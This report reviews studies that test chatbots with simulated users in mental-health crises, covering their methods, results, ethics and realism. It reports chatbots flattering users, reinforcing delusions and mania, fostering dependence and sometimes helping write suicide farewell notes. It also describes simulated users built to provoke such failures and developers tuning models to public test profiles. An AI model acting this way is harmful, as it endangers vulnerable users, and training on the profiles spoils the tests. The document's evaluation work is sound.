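All 30 SIM-VAIL profiles came with the same general instructions. The simulating model had to write naturally, let the symptoms shape its reasoning and steer towards the aim without stating it. It could express suicidal or paranoid thoughts but could not ask for explicit methods of self-harm, violence or crime. The test therefore picked up subtler failures than answering a forbidden question. Real users do sometimes ask for methods, however, and SIM-VAIL does not show how chatbots answer them.

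The simulating model also had to plan messages that were likely to make the chatbot fail. In a few hundred conversations, a simulated user like this can find weaknesses that ordinary users might reveal only after many thousands. The scores therefore do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, and the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, gives the same warning. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because real patients vary more than 30 profiles can. The term is reasonable for the range of possible failures but not for their frequency, since simulated users who try to provoke failures may well get more of them than real patients do.

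A different problem for Belli and colleagues was that language models imitated patients poorly. Early versions of their simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team told the model to match each person's way of speaking and to end the conversation if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer. Many simulated users then left in apparent frustration. This is probably more realistic, since real people also give up on software, but leaving early gives the chatbot less time to make a mistake.

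GPT-5 wrote the users' messages for the 2,160 scenarios in advance, with three to five for each stage of the illness, and the researchers sent them to every chatbot in the same order. Differences between chatbots therefore can't come from differences in what the user wrote, but the simulated users also can't become calmer or angrier in response to a reply. In one script, a young child thanks the chatbot for remembering her puppy's name "yesterday", although there is only one conversation and GPT-5 wrote her message before the chatbot had replied to anything.

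### Turns, stopping, repeats and controls

A SIM-VAIL conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulating model judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns. Stopping at a failure saves money but hides whether the chatbot would have recovered. To check the effect, Weilnhammer and colleagues continued 766 conversations to the full ten turns. The average score for concerning behaviour rose by only 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, so stopping early did little to distort the results up to ten turns.

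VERA-MH allows 30 turns, which gives simulated users time to mention suicidal thoughts late or in passing. But like SIM-VAIL, it starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so neither test can reproduce a spiral that builds over weeks.

SIM-VAIL combined five conditions with six aims to make 30 profiles. It ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The correlation between repeats was 0.75, which shows that the scores are fairly stable. By the design effect formula, it also means that three runs provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent conversations. Transluce ran far more conversations. If each of its 157 simulated users talked to each of the 77 model variants, there were about four conversations per pairing.

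Simulated healthy users serve as controls to test whether a chatbot's failures are related to illness. SIM-VAIL gave a psychologically healthy adult the same six aims, and Weilnhammer and colleagues interpret the lower scores mentioned earlier as confirming that the risk was specific to vulnerable users.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the user's condition, because the healthy users also had milder problems. The manic user who plays down symptoms is dismissing friends' or clinicians' warnings about a possible manic episode, while the healthy one is dismissing something like a week of poor sleep. Agreeing that the poor sleep is unimportant is a smaller mistake with any user. A stricter control would keep the request the same and change only the facts about the person, as Jiang and colleagues did by altering one sentence.

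VERA-MH apparently doesn't penalize a chatbot for raising unnecessary alarm, such as urging a crisis line on someone who is merely tired. Ten of its simulated users have no suicide risk, so their conversations could in principle reveal this mistake. But if the judge finds no sign of risk in a conversation, it marks the scoring criteria as not relevant and stops.

### Which users drew the worst replies

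SIM-VAIL's judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, followed by those with depression or insecure attachment, and lowest for those with OCD. The chatbots' replies were worst when the user wanted to have an extreme state admired, depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky step, and mildest when the user wanted reassurance.

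The most dangerous profiles were users with depression, mania or psychosis who wanted their illness admired or played down, or who wanted to depend on the chatbot. When depressed users presented their suffering as a sign of depth, the replies moved towards enabling self-harm. Chatbots generally handled OCD well, but they did worse when users wanted help organising their rituals or began to rely on the chatbot emotionally. Testing only one aim per condition could easily have missed these differences.

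Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, close to the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but it shows how widely chatbots on sale at the same time can differ. Some, such as Grok 4, behaved badly with nearly every simulated user, while the behavior of GPT-5 and the Gemini models depended much more on the user's profile.

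Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the user in these conversations, so it was partly testing itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested it again with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still better than GPT-5's 3.02 in the original test. They say this rules out that Claude did well only because related models ran the test. But they report a second test only for Claude, so they are comparing scores from two different setups. Favouritism is unlikely to explain so wide a lead. Still, Claude's score almost doubled when another model played the user and judged the replies, so absolute scores from different simulators are hard to compare.

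### How support can feed an illness

Weilnhammer and colleagues designed SIM-VAIL to look for vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops. In these loops, an illness leads a person to want a certain kind of response, and a chatbot trained to be supportive provides it. The response strengthens the belief or habit behind the request, so the person asks again with more conviction or more need.

Which responses are harmful depends on the user's condition. If someone in psychosis writes that the driver of a parked van is watching them, a chatbot that praises their intuition reinforces the belief. If a person with OCD asks whether they are really safe and the chatbot says yes, they feel relief and learn to ask again at the next doubt. Someone with a deep fear of abandonment may have less reason to call a friend after the chatbot says it will never leave. A judge who saw any of these replies on its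 own could find it considerate.

The results partly support this account. SIM-VAIL scored 13 aspects of mental-health risk, and the kinds of harm differed between users as predicted. Failures tended towards overt harm, including harm to others, with psychosis and mania, and towards dependence, avoidance and empty reassurance with the other three conditions. But these differences were secondary. Conversations that were bad in one respect were mostly bad in several, and a single dimension, running from good therapeutic quality to generally concerning behaviour, explained 62.4% of the variation in scores. The dimension that separated these kinds of harm explained 8.5%.

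Reassurance in OCD is the clearest example of a helpful response that keeps an illness going, yet it was not among the high-scoring pairings, which fits the theory poorly. Chatbots may have learned to limit reassurance, or a judge may have trouble detecting harm in a calm, friendly answer.

SIM-VAIL's larger limitation is that it measures only the chatbot's half of the feedback loop, not whether a person's conviction grows or their ability to cope shrinks. A simulated user has no conviction to measure, and it is instructed to keep steering towards its aim whatever the chatbot replies. The experiment can therefore show that chatbots respond in ways that are dangerous according to the theory, but not that these responses make anyone more ill.

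### Rewriting a single message

To find out what drives the escalation, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no such replies. Among the other eight chatbots, 518 of 720 conversations (72%) contained one early enough to use, though again the simulated users were trying to elicit such replies.

In the first experiment, a language model rewrote the user message that came just before the bad reply, keeping the person, tone and context but putting less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot then generated new replies to both versions, and its replies to the lower-pressure version were much less concerning. The danger therefore depended heavily on the wording of a single message, and not only on the chatbot's character or the earlier conversation.

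The second experiment kept the user's message the same but replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. The conversation then continued, with the same simulated user still pushing. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in the original version, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading over the five turns that the researchers followed. The difference averaged about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

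This suggests that a filter that catches the first bad reply would also improve later ones. But 0.4 points is a small gain in a conversation that had already reached 7, so developers would still need to filter later replies. The effect on a real person could be larger if the safer reply changed their mind, but a simulated user with fixed instructions can hardly show this.

### Whether danger grows as the chat goes on

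SIM-VAIL's average scores rose from turn to turn, but individual conversations followed four patterns. Some stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong after the first turn and stayed bad, and some went wrong and then recovered. Scores rose earliest and most sharply when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or have it admire an extreme state.

The 2,160 staged scenarios produced nearly the opposite trend. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested GPT-5, two openly available models from Meta and Google, and Euryale, a community-made model popular for role-play. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more likely. GPT-5's share of harmful replies fell from 20.8% at the first stage of illness to 6.9% at the fourth. The Meta and Google models also improved, but Euryale did not.

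The difference probably lies in how the users behave. The scripted users' messages become more explicit as they get sicker, which makes a crisis easier to recognise, so these tests mostly measure how early a chatbot notices. SIM-VAIL's users hide their aim and adapt to whatever the chatbot has just conceded, so its tests measure how long the chatbot resists. The type of chatbot also matters. 404 Media reported on a study of delusional conversations in which the safer models grew more cautious as the chats went on.

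In the staged scenarios, performance seems to collapse in the most extreme crises. At the fifth stage, 86.5% of Euryale's replies made matters worse, and the other two open models also deteriorated. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that safety training on moderate cases does not carry over to the worst ones. But only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage, and homicide was already one of the two hardest subjects, so the subject may explain the decline as much as the severity does.

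Across the four models and all stages after the harmless opening messages, the judge rated 37% of replies as making things worse and 53% as making them better. These shares depend heavily on the choice of models, since the judge rated 86.7% of GPT-5's replies as making things better, compared with 25.8% of Euryale's. The judge was also given each scenario's expected harmful outcome but not the earlier conversation, which may have made it more likely to rate replies as harmful.

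### How newer models compare

Transluce used its simulated users mainly to compare models over time. It compared 77 model variants, which American and Chinese developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The judges scored 14 behaviours, half with well-understood effects on people in crisis and half with less clear effects. Data from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use their chatbots helped make the simulated users more realistic.

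The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, a range wide enough to matter to anyone choosing a chatbot. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Because the same simulated users can be run against old and new models, the drop is good evidence of improvement. But the rates are a poor guide to how often the newest models do this to the public, since Transluce designed many of the 157 users as difficult edge cases.

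Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The average of about 650 conversations per variant is less reassuring if repeat conversations with the same user add little information, because the rule of three then applies to the 157 users instead. Even if all of them were relevant to suicide, a model with no observed failures could still fail with 3/157 of such users, or 1.9%.

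Many of the remaining failures occurred when the user presented the situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with a story about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and they sometimes helped write farewell notes to relatives. Transluce counts the fiction as a grey area, which is reasonable because people also write about suicide to understand a death or to get through a bad night. The people who build a simulation can decide in advance that the writer is suicidal, but a chatbot has to guess whether a real user is.

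According to Axios' *Study* (2026), helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note anyway. This counts as progress, because older models were more likely to give only the harmful part. However, a rubric that only checks for a crisis line would pass such a reply. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend showed her some fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

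Chatbots are also still unreliable at referring users to help. Transluce found that newer models connected users with human support more often than older ones did. But *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. This gap is a good reason to score detection and referral separately, as VERA-MH does.

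Most of these tests reach the chatbot through the developer interface, which lets a program send text straight to the model. The public uses an app, where the company may add its own instructions, a memory of past chats and safety filters. SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH both used the developer interface. Tests run this way are cheap and repeatable, but they don't show whether the app is safer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from banners that point to crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the app.

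That makes results from the developer interface more credible for current chatbots, though VERA-MH, which scores only the model's text, would miss the banners. Nobody outside the companies can now make the comparison for the older models. GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Soelberg case, was no longer available in ChatGPT when Transluce ran its tests, so its high rate of reinforcing delusions was measured only through the developer interface. The version Soelberg used may have behaved differently.

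## Ethical safeguards when simulating people in crisis

A researcher could in principle have tested whether GPT-4o reinforces delusions by asking people with delusions to talk to it. But that might have made some of them more ill, and the researcher would have knowingly exposed them to a product already suspected of reinforcing delusions. Transluce uses simulated users partly to avoid this.

Releasing a chatbot and waiting for reports of harm is no more ethical, because it makes users test subjects without their consent. Monperrus and Stenqvist, two software developers interviewed in *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (Frances, 2026), call it "unconscionable to treat the public like experimental guinea pigs". Belli and colleagues decided against using actors as patients in VERA-MH, their test of suicide risk, because it would be expensive and they think that asking people to pretend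 to be such users raises its own ethical questions.

Simulations can't show how real people respond to chatbots. Morrin, for instance, wants to know whether users take up the help that a chatbot offers. A simulated user may write that she is calling a crisis line, but that isn't evidence that a real person would. Simulations also can't settle whether an abrupt refusal hurts anyone. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore present their SIM-VAIL scores as estimates of how chatbots behave, not as clinical predictions for individual users.

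Simulating people in crisis still involves real people. The profiles depict illnesses that real people have and sometimes draw on their conversations, and someone has to read the output.

### Who writes the profiles

Clinicians wrote or checked the profiles for SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH. A working group of more than 30 experts, from organisations such as Harvard Medical School and the helpline Crisis Text Line, helped Transluce define the behaviours that the judges score. OpenAI developed the test described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts.

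Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, while people write to chatbots much more directly. Someone who has spent whole nights typing to a chatbot while manic can help fill that gap, because they know what they wrote and what they wanted to hear. The clearest documented attempt to use such knowledge is VERA-MH's 60-day comment period, which was open to people with lived experience and advocacy groups as well as clinicians and developers. Spring Health (2026), the company behind the test, asked for public comment again in September on a new rubric about harm from others. But commenting on a draft gives former patients less influence than writing it. Evaluators could pay them to write or rewrite the simulated users' messages.

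Clinical literature without input from clinicians is an even weaker basis for simulating patients. When Frances interviewed Monperrus and Stenqvist in February 2026, they were building their simulated patients from diagnostic descriptions and documented cases of harm. They were still looking for a clinical co-founder and had not yet asked practitioners whether the simulations seemed realistic.

### Stereotypes of illness, race and sex

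A stereotyped profile is demeaning and weakens the test. If every simulated user with psychosis rants about the police, a developer can pass with a model that recognises only users who do that. Evaluators can't rely on the simulating model to supply variety. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated patients tend to answer like an average patient, and that neither larger models nor published personas make them as varied as real respondents. *PatientAct* (2026) describes a system that simulates therapy clients, with situations written by hand under expert supervision and deliberately varied client backgrounds, but still warns that the profiles could reinforce stereotypes of mental illness.

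The easiest safeguard for race and sex is to leave them out, as VERA-MH does with race. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not design their profiles to represent sex differences, and say their study supports no conclusions about them.

Leaving these traits in also makes the results harder to interpret. In the scenarios of Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, elderly users may have received fewer helpful replies because of their age, or because GPT-5 wrote their messages in a stereotyped style. The paired design that Jiang and colleagues used can separate the two, because it changes only one stated fact and the simulating model does not have to act out a race or a sex. This design would miss unfairness towards people who write in a dialect. To detect that, the evaluator would need messages from people who write that way.

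Culture is harder to vary in simulated profiles. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles mainly reflect people and values in the United States and that their test exists only in English. They advise against translating it automatically because indirect ways of mentioning suicide differ between languages.

### Conversations borrowed from real people

The best guide to how people in crisis write is their own writing, which is also some of the most private text there is. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some volunteers sent in their logs through a survey that an ethics board had approved, and every question was optional. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people with such experiences. With each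 person's consent, the project had identifiers removed before the researchers saw the logs, and it shared no demographic details.

Removing names does not make a log anonymous. Some participants had given their logs to journalists, so a reader who knows the press coverage might recognise a case from a short summary. At least one user had died, so someone else had to decide whether to share the messages. Long chats also describe relatives, neighbours and colleagues, whose permission is rarely practical to get.

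Anonymised, aggregated data is a safer source. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats from a set period and sent Transluce the patterns they found, without the conversations. This protects identity much better than editing transcripts, but it doesn't replace consent, because a user's chats can contribute to a pattern without the user hearing of the study.

People who write publicly about a crisis have not necessarily agreed to have their words used as test items. ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets* contains 2,252 examples selected from publicly available conversations about mental health. *Beyond Prompt* (2026), which simulates patients with cognitive impairment, handled public material more carefully. Its researchers started from medical samples with names and dates already altered or missing, removed any remaining identifiers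 and released none of the original text.

PatientAct used no patient data. This protects privacy best, but it makes realism depend on the experts' existing beliefs about patients and on what the model has already learned about them. Aggregate data is probably the best compromise for most tests, with logs used with consent to supply details that aggregates can't.

### Raters and dangerous text

People have to read some of the conversations to check the automated judges' scores. In the SIM-VAIL study, 27 doctors rated 375 of the 6,329 exchanges. A session typically covered 16 exchanges, took 22 minutes and paid $65. Short sessions limit how much distressing material any one person reads, although one of the researchers, a psychiatrist, also scored 270 whole conversations. The doctors' study ran as part of Microsoft's product development and "was not considered human subjects research". That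 classification usually removes the need for an ethics board's approval, but doctors can still find the material distressing.

PatientAct's raters all had backgrounds in psychology. The researchers told them about the content beforehand, obtained their consent to release the ratings and paid them 200 yuan, about $28.50. No raters reported distress, but that is reassuring only if someone asked them about it. The ethics statement does not mention a right to stop partway. Evaluators should put that right in writing, pay raters in full even if they stop early, and contact them afterwards to ask how they are.

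Weilnhammer and colleagues banned requests for methods of self-harm to make sure that failures came from the chatbot's behaviour and not from a plainly forbidden request. The ban also protects people who read the transcripts, but not completely, because a chatbot can still volunteer a method. To check the judge, the researchers also told Grok 4 to write replies that would get the maximum score on each of 13 scales, one of which concerns self-harm. These replies need stricter handling than the profiles because they are meant to be as harmful as possible.

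### What to publish

Transluce and the SIM-VAIL researchers both released nearly everything that a critic would need.

| | Transluce | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Over 50,000, with more than a million judging results | The SIM-VAIL conversations and healthy controls, with scores |
| Profiles and rubrics | Released | Released |
| Software for rerunning the test | Planned for release by the end of 2026 | Released under a licence that allows almost any use |
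| Data about real users | A privacy-preserving dataset on mental-health chats with ChatGPT and Claude | None, since all the users are simulated |
| Relations with developers | Template contract and detailed disclosure | Statement of funding and competing interests |

This openness has already proved useful. Only the published instructions show that SIM-VAIL's healthy controls had milder problems than its patients.

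The drawback of publishing test materials is that developers can train on them. VERA-MH generates new conversations for every test, but its 100 profiles stay the same, and Belli and colleagues concede that a developer could tune a model to them. A developer could also report only its best run unless an outsider checks the settings. Training on the profiles does no harm in itself, and users benefit if the improvement extends to other people in crisis, but evaluators can no longer use the test to tell whether it does.

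Released text can also do harm directly. A transcript in which a model helps write a farewell note is useful to researchers but could endanger a suicidal reader. *SSR* (2026), which simulates patients who are ashamed of their illness, warns that people could simulate vulnerable states to manipulate others or generate distressing content.

Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure". According to a summary by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, this means evaluators should explain what they tested and how, but withhold details such as datasets on biological weapons. In a mental-health test, evaluators would withhold any reply that describes a method of self-harm, along with the messages that most reliably made a model fail. They could publish the score and a description instead.

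Keeping some profiles secret also helps to detect training on the public ones, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose an evaluator has 157 profiles, as Transluce does, and publishes 120. A model then fails with 5% of the public profiles and 15% of the 37 secret ones. Counting one result per profile, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/120 + 0.15 × 0.85/37) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. Splitting the profiles evenly lowers the standard error to 4.7 points, which is just enough to make the gap convincing. The evaluator would have to withhold about half the profiles, which is a lot to give up in scrutiny.

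### Who pays and who supplies the data

Evaluators often need help from the companies whose products they test. Transluce got its usage patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic, and special access from them and Google DeepMind. A company that supplies usage patterns could influence the results without changing any scores, for instance by choosing which period to scan. Withholding the conversations themselves protects users, but it also makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer, because Transluce could hardly check the patterns without them. Simulated users modelled on people who use ChatGPT and Claude may also be less similar to the users of other chatbots.

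Transluce responded by publishing a template of the contracts it signed with the three companies, in which readers can look for terms such as a right to delay or block publication. It also reported the conditions of the evaluation under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which is a network of independent evaluation organisations. The invitation to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* event shows that Transluce hosted the network's launch. Evaluators are therefore setting their own rules, which is better than having none but weaker than an outside audit.

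Public money from a UK AI Security Institute fund paid for SIM-VAIL's simulations, and Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings. Matthew Nour, who supervised the project and ran the rating study, works for Microsoft and owns its stock, and Veith Weilnhammer is a paid consultant for Microsoft AI. The study tested nine chatbots, but not Microsoft's own, Copilot. The researchers declare these interests, and nothing suggests that the interests altered the scores, but a ranking of competitors that omits the employer's product is bound to raise doubts. Since the software is public, anyone with access to Copilot's underlying model can run the same tests on it.

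Other tests come from companies with a stake in what counts as safe. Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, sells mental-health care, and OpenAI wrote MentalHealthBench while selling ChatGPT. Belli and colleagues answer that VERA-MH was not released alongside any product and that its open code makes it harder for one company to manipulate. Monperrus and Stenqvist hope to sell stress tests to AI companies, so the companies they test would be their customers. Any sale would have to require publishing every result, including those the customer dislikes.

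### Volunteers with a history of illness

Some questions that simulation leaves open need human participants. Morrin proposes a pool of consenting patients for low-risk, supervised studies comparing chatbot settings, such as different levels of flattery or ways of ending a conversation. Researchers would then measure how firmly participants held a belief, much as persuasion researchers already do.

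People with a history of psychosis can already use chatbots at home unsupervised, so excluding them from research leaves them exposed to the product and developers guessing about its effects. Trials with patients are also possible in principle. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list. But that trial offered participants something that might help them, whereas a study of flattery would give some participants a chatbot the researchers expect to be worse.

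The main argument against testing chatbots on vulnerable volunteers is that someone who relapses can lose their job or die, and a delusion can continue after the session. A person who consents while well may also lose the judgement needed to withdraw as they become ill. Careful researchers would exclude anyone currently unwell and supervise everyone else, so they would be studying the people least likely to come to harm, in unusually safe conditions. A small study also can't rule out rare harm. If 100 volunteers finish without a relapse, a true relapse rate of 3% is still plausible under the rule of three.

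A narrower study would be easier to justify. Volunteers in stable remission could talk to either a current chatbot or a more cautious version of it, so nobody would be exposed to anything riskier than what they can already use at home. A clinician would read along and could end the session, and each volunteer would name someone in advance who could withdraw them from the study. The researchers would measure how much volunteers' certainty in their beliefs changed over an hour, without waiting for anyone to relapse. This could show whether cautious replies leave people more open to doubt. Evaluators should still use simulated users to study deliberately flattering chatbots, because this design would not justify giving one to people prone to delusions.

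## Whether simulated patients behave like real ones

Testing a chatbot on simulated users avoids putting real patients at risk, but the results are only useful if the simulated users behave enough like patients. Researchers can check this in four ways, and a simulator that does well on one may do badly on another.

The easiest thing to check is whether the simulated patients' messages look real. Clinicians read the messages and judge whether a patient could have written them. Their approval means that experienced readers found nothing obviously wrong with the text.

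To check this statistically, researchers compare many simulated conversations with many human ones on measures such as message length, vocabulary or how quickly the mood changes. A match shows that the simulated users resemble patients as a group, including in how much they differ from one another.

Researchers also check how simulated users respond to the chatbot's latest message. When a chatbot questions a delusion, a real patient may become angry, change the subject or start hiding the belief. If simulated users react differently, the rest of the conversation will differ from a real one.

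For a safety score, the most important test of simulated users is whether a chatbot's failures with them predict its failures with real users. If chatbots that fail more in simulation also fail more in real use, a developer can use the simulation to choose between versions before release. If the failure rates also match, the developer can estimate how many failures to expect.

A simulated manic user might write convincing messages but calm down as soon as the chatbot suggests sleep. This would make the chatbot look safer than it is, even if a clinician approved every message. A test whose simulated users write clumsily might still rank chatbots in the right order.

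### What clinicians' ratings show

The doctors who rated SIM-VAIL's exchanges gave them an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. Clinicians who rated conversations from VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, also generally found its simulated users realistic.

The doctors' average rating of 4.15 is hard to interpret without real messages rated on the same scale. If the doctors had read a mixture of real and simulated messages without knowing which was which, the real ones might have averaged 4.9 or 4.1. Doctors also know patients mainly from consultations, and people may write differently to a chatbot at three in the morning.

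Experts found more to criticise when they had two conversations to compare. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) showed 20 mental health professionals pairs of simulated conversations based on the same depressed patient and asked which was closer to how a real patient would talk. The professionals described the less convincing patients as too polished and self-aware, with sophisticated vocabulary, little hesitation and a "coherent story" in place of spontaneous distress. They agreed only moderately, so approval from one or two clinicians is weak evidence of realism.

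A language model cannot simply replace clinicians in judging how realistic simulated patients are. Hoang and colleagues cite an earlier study of a patient simulator in which a language model's realism scores were inversely related to the experts' ratings.

### How simulated depression differs from human conversation

*PSI-Bench* is mainly a statistical comparison. The researchers started from human conversations about depression, each with a profile of the person in the patient's role. They gave the profiles to 14 patient simulators, made by combining seven models with two published methods for simulating patients. The simulators then had conversations of up to 16 turns with a language model playing the therapist.

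| | Human conversations | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Vocabulary | Repetitive, with large differences between people | More varied, with small differences |
| Stuck on the problem, with little reflection | Over 40% of people throughout the 16 turns | Most move on by about turn 3 |
| Emotionally neutral messages | Roughly 30% to 50% at any turn | Very few after the first turn |

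To turn the gap in length into a score, Hoang and colleagues used

similarity = 100 × exp(−|ln(*c*ₛ/*c*ₕ)|),

where *c*ₛ is the simulator's average word count and *c*ₕ the human one. This is the smaller count divided by the larger, times 100. For words per message, the briefest simulator therefore gets 18/64, or 28 points, and the wordiest gets 6.

The measure of vocabulary was the average number of words a person writes before the share of different words drops to 72%. People with depression often repeat words and ideas, so their scores tend to be low. The simulated patients had higher scores, and their scores were all similar, so adding more of them gives an evaluator less variety than one would expect from their number.

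These differences could make a chatbot look safer than it is. A 300-word message that mentions hopelessness, lost sleep and a dead friend gives a chatbot more signs of distress to detect than an 18-word message that mentions only one of them. And if simulated patients start to feel better by the fourth turn whatever the chatbot writes, the chatbot gets credit for an improvement it did not cause.

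The human conversations came from actors and crowd workers because privacy and ethics limit access to real therapy records. The comparison therefore shows how models differ from people, some of whom were acting, and is only indirect evidence of how models differ from real patients. The two simulation methods were also designed for training counsellors. SIM-VAIL instructed its simulated users to keep pushing towards a harmful aim. This probably prevents them from recovering quickly, but may make them more persistent than real patients.

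More capable models will not necessarily simulate patients more realistically. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resembled human patients more closely than the larger gpt-oss-120b with both simulation methods, and the best simulator used a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. But the seven models tested were mostly small or mid-sized open ones, so the ranking does not show how well the strongest current models would do.

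### Why a language model may play a patient badly

Safety training is one likely reason simulated patients differ from real ones. Hoang and colleagues, citing earlier research on simulated depression, say that it limits a model's ability to imitate depressive speech. Developers train models to be calm and constructive, and this still affects how they write when they are supposed to sound hopeless.

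Simulated patients also tend to disclose too much. The professionals in the *PSI-Bench* study noticed that they explained their feelings clearly and proposed their own coping strategies early, whereas many real patients struggle to put anything into words. That makes a test of how a chatbot handles suicide risk too easy, which is a reason to vary how openly the simulated users disclose, as VERA-MH does.

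The same polished writing is probably a bigger problem when simulating mania or disorganised psychotic thinking, where real messages can be hard to follow. This is an inference from depression, the only condition *PSI-Bench* covers. The concern applies less to delusions, which a patient can describe clearly.

Most tests also start each conversation afresh, so the simulated user has no history with the chatbot. An evaluator can write into the brief that the user has talked to the chatbot every night since March, but must then guess how those conversations have affected the user.

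### Training a simulator on real users

Researchers can train a simulator on real conversations instead of only giving it instructions. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, used sessions with Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. They trained an open model from Meta to reproduce what users had written in up to 160,000 sessions. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and used its output to improve the simulator.

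After each user message, the discriminator estimates the probability *p* that the session is real. The researchers scored message *t* by how far it moved that estimate:

score = ln(*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)) − ln(*p*ₜ₋₁/(1 − *p*ₜ₋₁))

A message that lowers the estimate from 50% to 20% scores ln(0.25), or about −1.4. For the messages with the highest and lowest scores, the simulator wrote eight alternatives, and the researchers trained it to prefer the ones that looked real. They did this three times, training a new discriminator each time.

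The discriminator also reads the chatbot's messages, so it can mark down a user message that would be plausible on its own but is an odd response to what the chatbot has just written.

Models that were instructed to play users but not trained on real sessions were unrealistically compliant. GPT-5, acting as judge, found faults in 0.98% to 2.54% of the chatbot messages sent to these simulated users, compared with 3.02% in real sessions. With simulators trained on real sessions, the figure was 3.07% to 3.31%. Compliant users apparently give a chatbot fewer chances to go wrong. Tests such as SIM-VAIL tell the simulated user to provoke failures, which biases results in the opposite direction, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

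After the adversarial training, a discriminator still classified about three quarters of cases correctly overall, and about nine in ten at the 25th turn, although Zhu and colleagues describe its final performance as close to guessing. The simulated users were hard to detect in their first message but became easier to detect as the conversation went on. That is a serious weakness for research on delusional spirals, which develop over long conversations.

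A more direct way to check reactions would be to stop a real conversation just after a chatbot's reply, have the simulator write the next message many times, and compare those messages with what users actually wrote at similar points. This could reveal a simulator that resists as often as real users do overall, but at the wrong moments.

### Whether simulated failures predict real ones

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their simulated users could predict the chatbot's fault rate among real users. They ran the simulated users with 14 versions of the chatbot and compared each version's fault rate with its rate among real users. The correlation was 0.82 with the best simulator and 0.48 with GPT-4o playing the user from instructions alone.

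Fourteen chatbots is a small sample for estimating a correlation. By the usual formula, the 95% interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, and the one around 0.48 from just below zero to about 0.81. The 0.82 also comes from the second of three rounds of training, and the third round gave 0.78. Picking the best of several results tends to overstate the correlation. Still, training against the discriminator probably helped, because after the second and third rounds the simulator also came closer to the real mix of faults than any model working from instructions alone. Training only to reproduce real sessions gave a correlation of 0.53 and a mix of faults further from the real one than two of the three instructed models produced.

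The researchers gave the simulator real users' profiles, summaries of their earlier sessions and information about the session it was to imitate. An evaluator who invents a patient from a clinical description has none of this information, so the correlation is much weaker evidence for SIM-VAIL or VERA-MH than for simulators built on real users' records.

Most of the faults were also unlike the harms at issue here. They included unclear wording, invented facts and replies that dismissed the user's feelings. A version of the chatbot that writes clearly might still encourage a delusion. The study therefore shows that simulation can predict ordinary faults in one company's product, but not whether it can predict failures with users who are psychotic, manic or suicidal.

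### What nineteen real histories contain

Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who had tested chatbots with written scenarios, came to think that simulations were not enough. He told Tech Policy Press in *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* that his team wanted to see how such problems appeared in real people's conversations. Moore and colleagues then collected chat logs from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. Some users wrote tens of thousands of messages within months.

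The median length of those conversations was 14 messages, no longer than many simulated ones, but a few very long conversations raised the mean to about 82. A ten-turn test therefore resembles a typical single conversation fairly well, but it leaves out the very long ones and the hundreds of other conversations that the same person has had.

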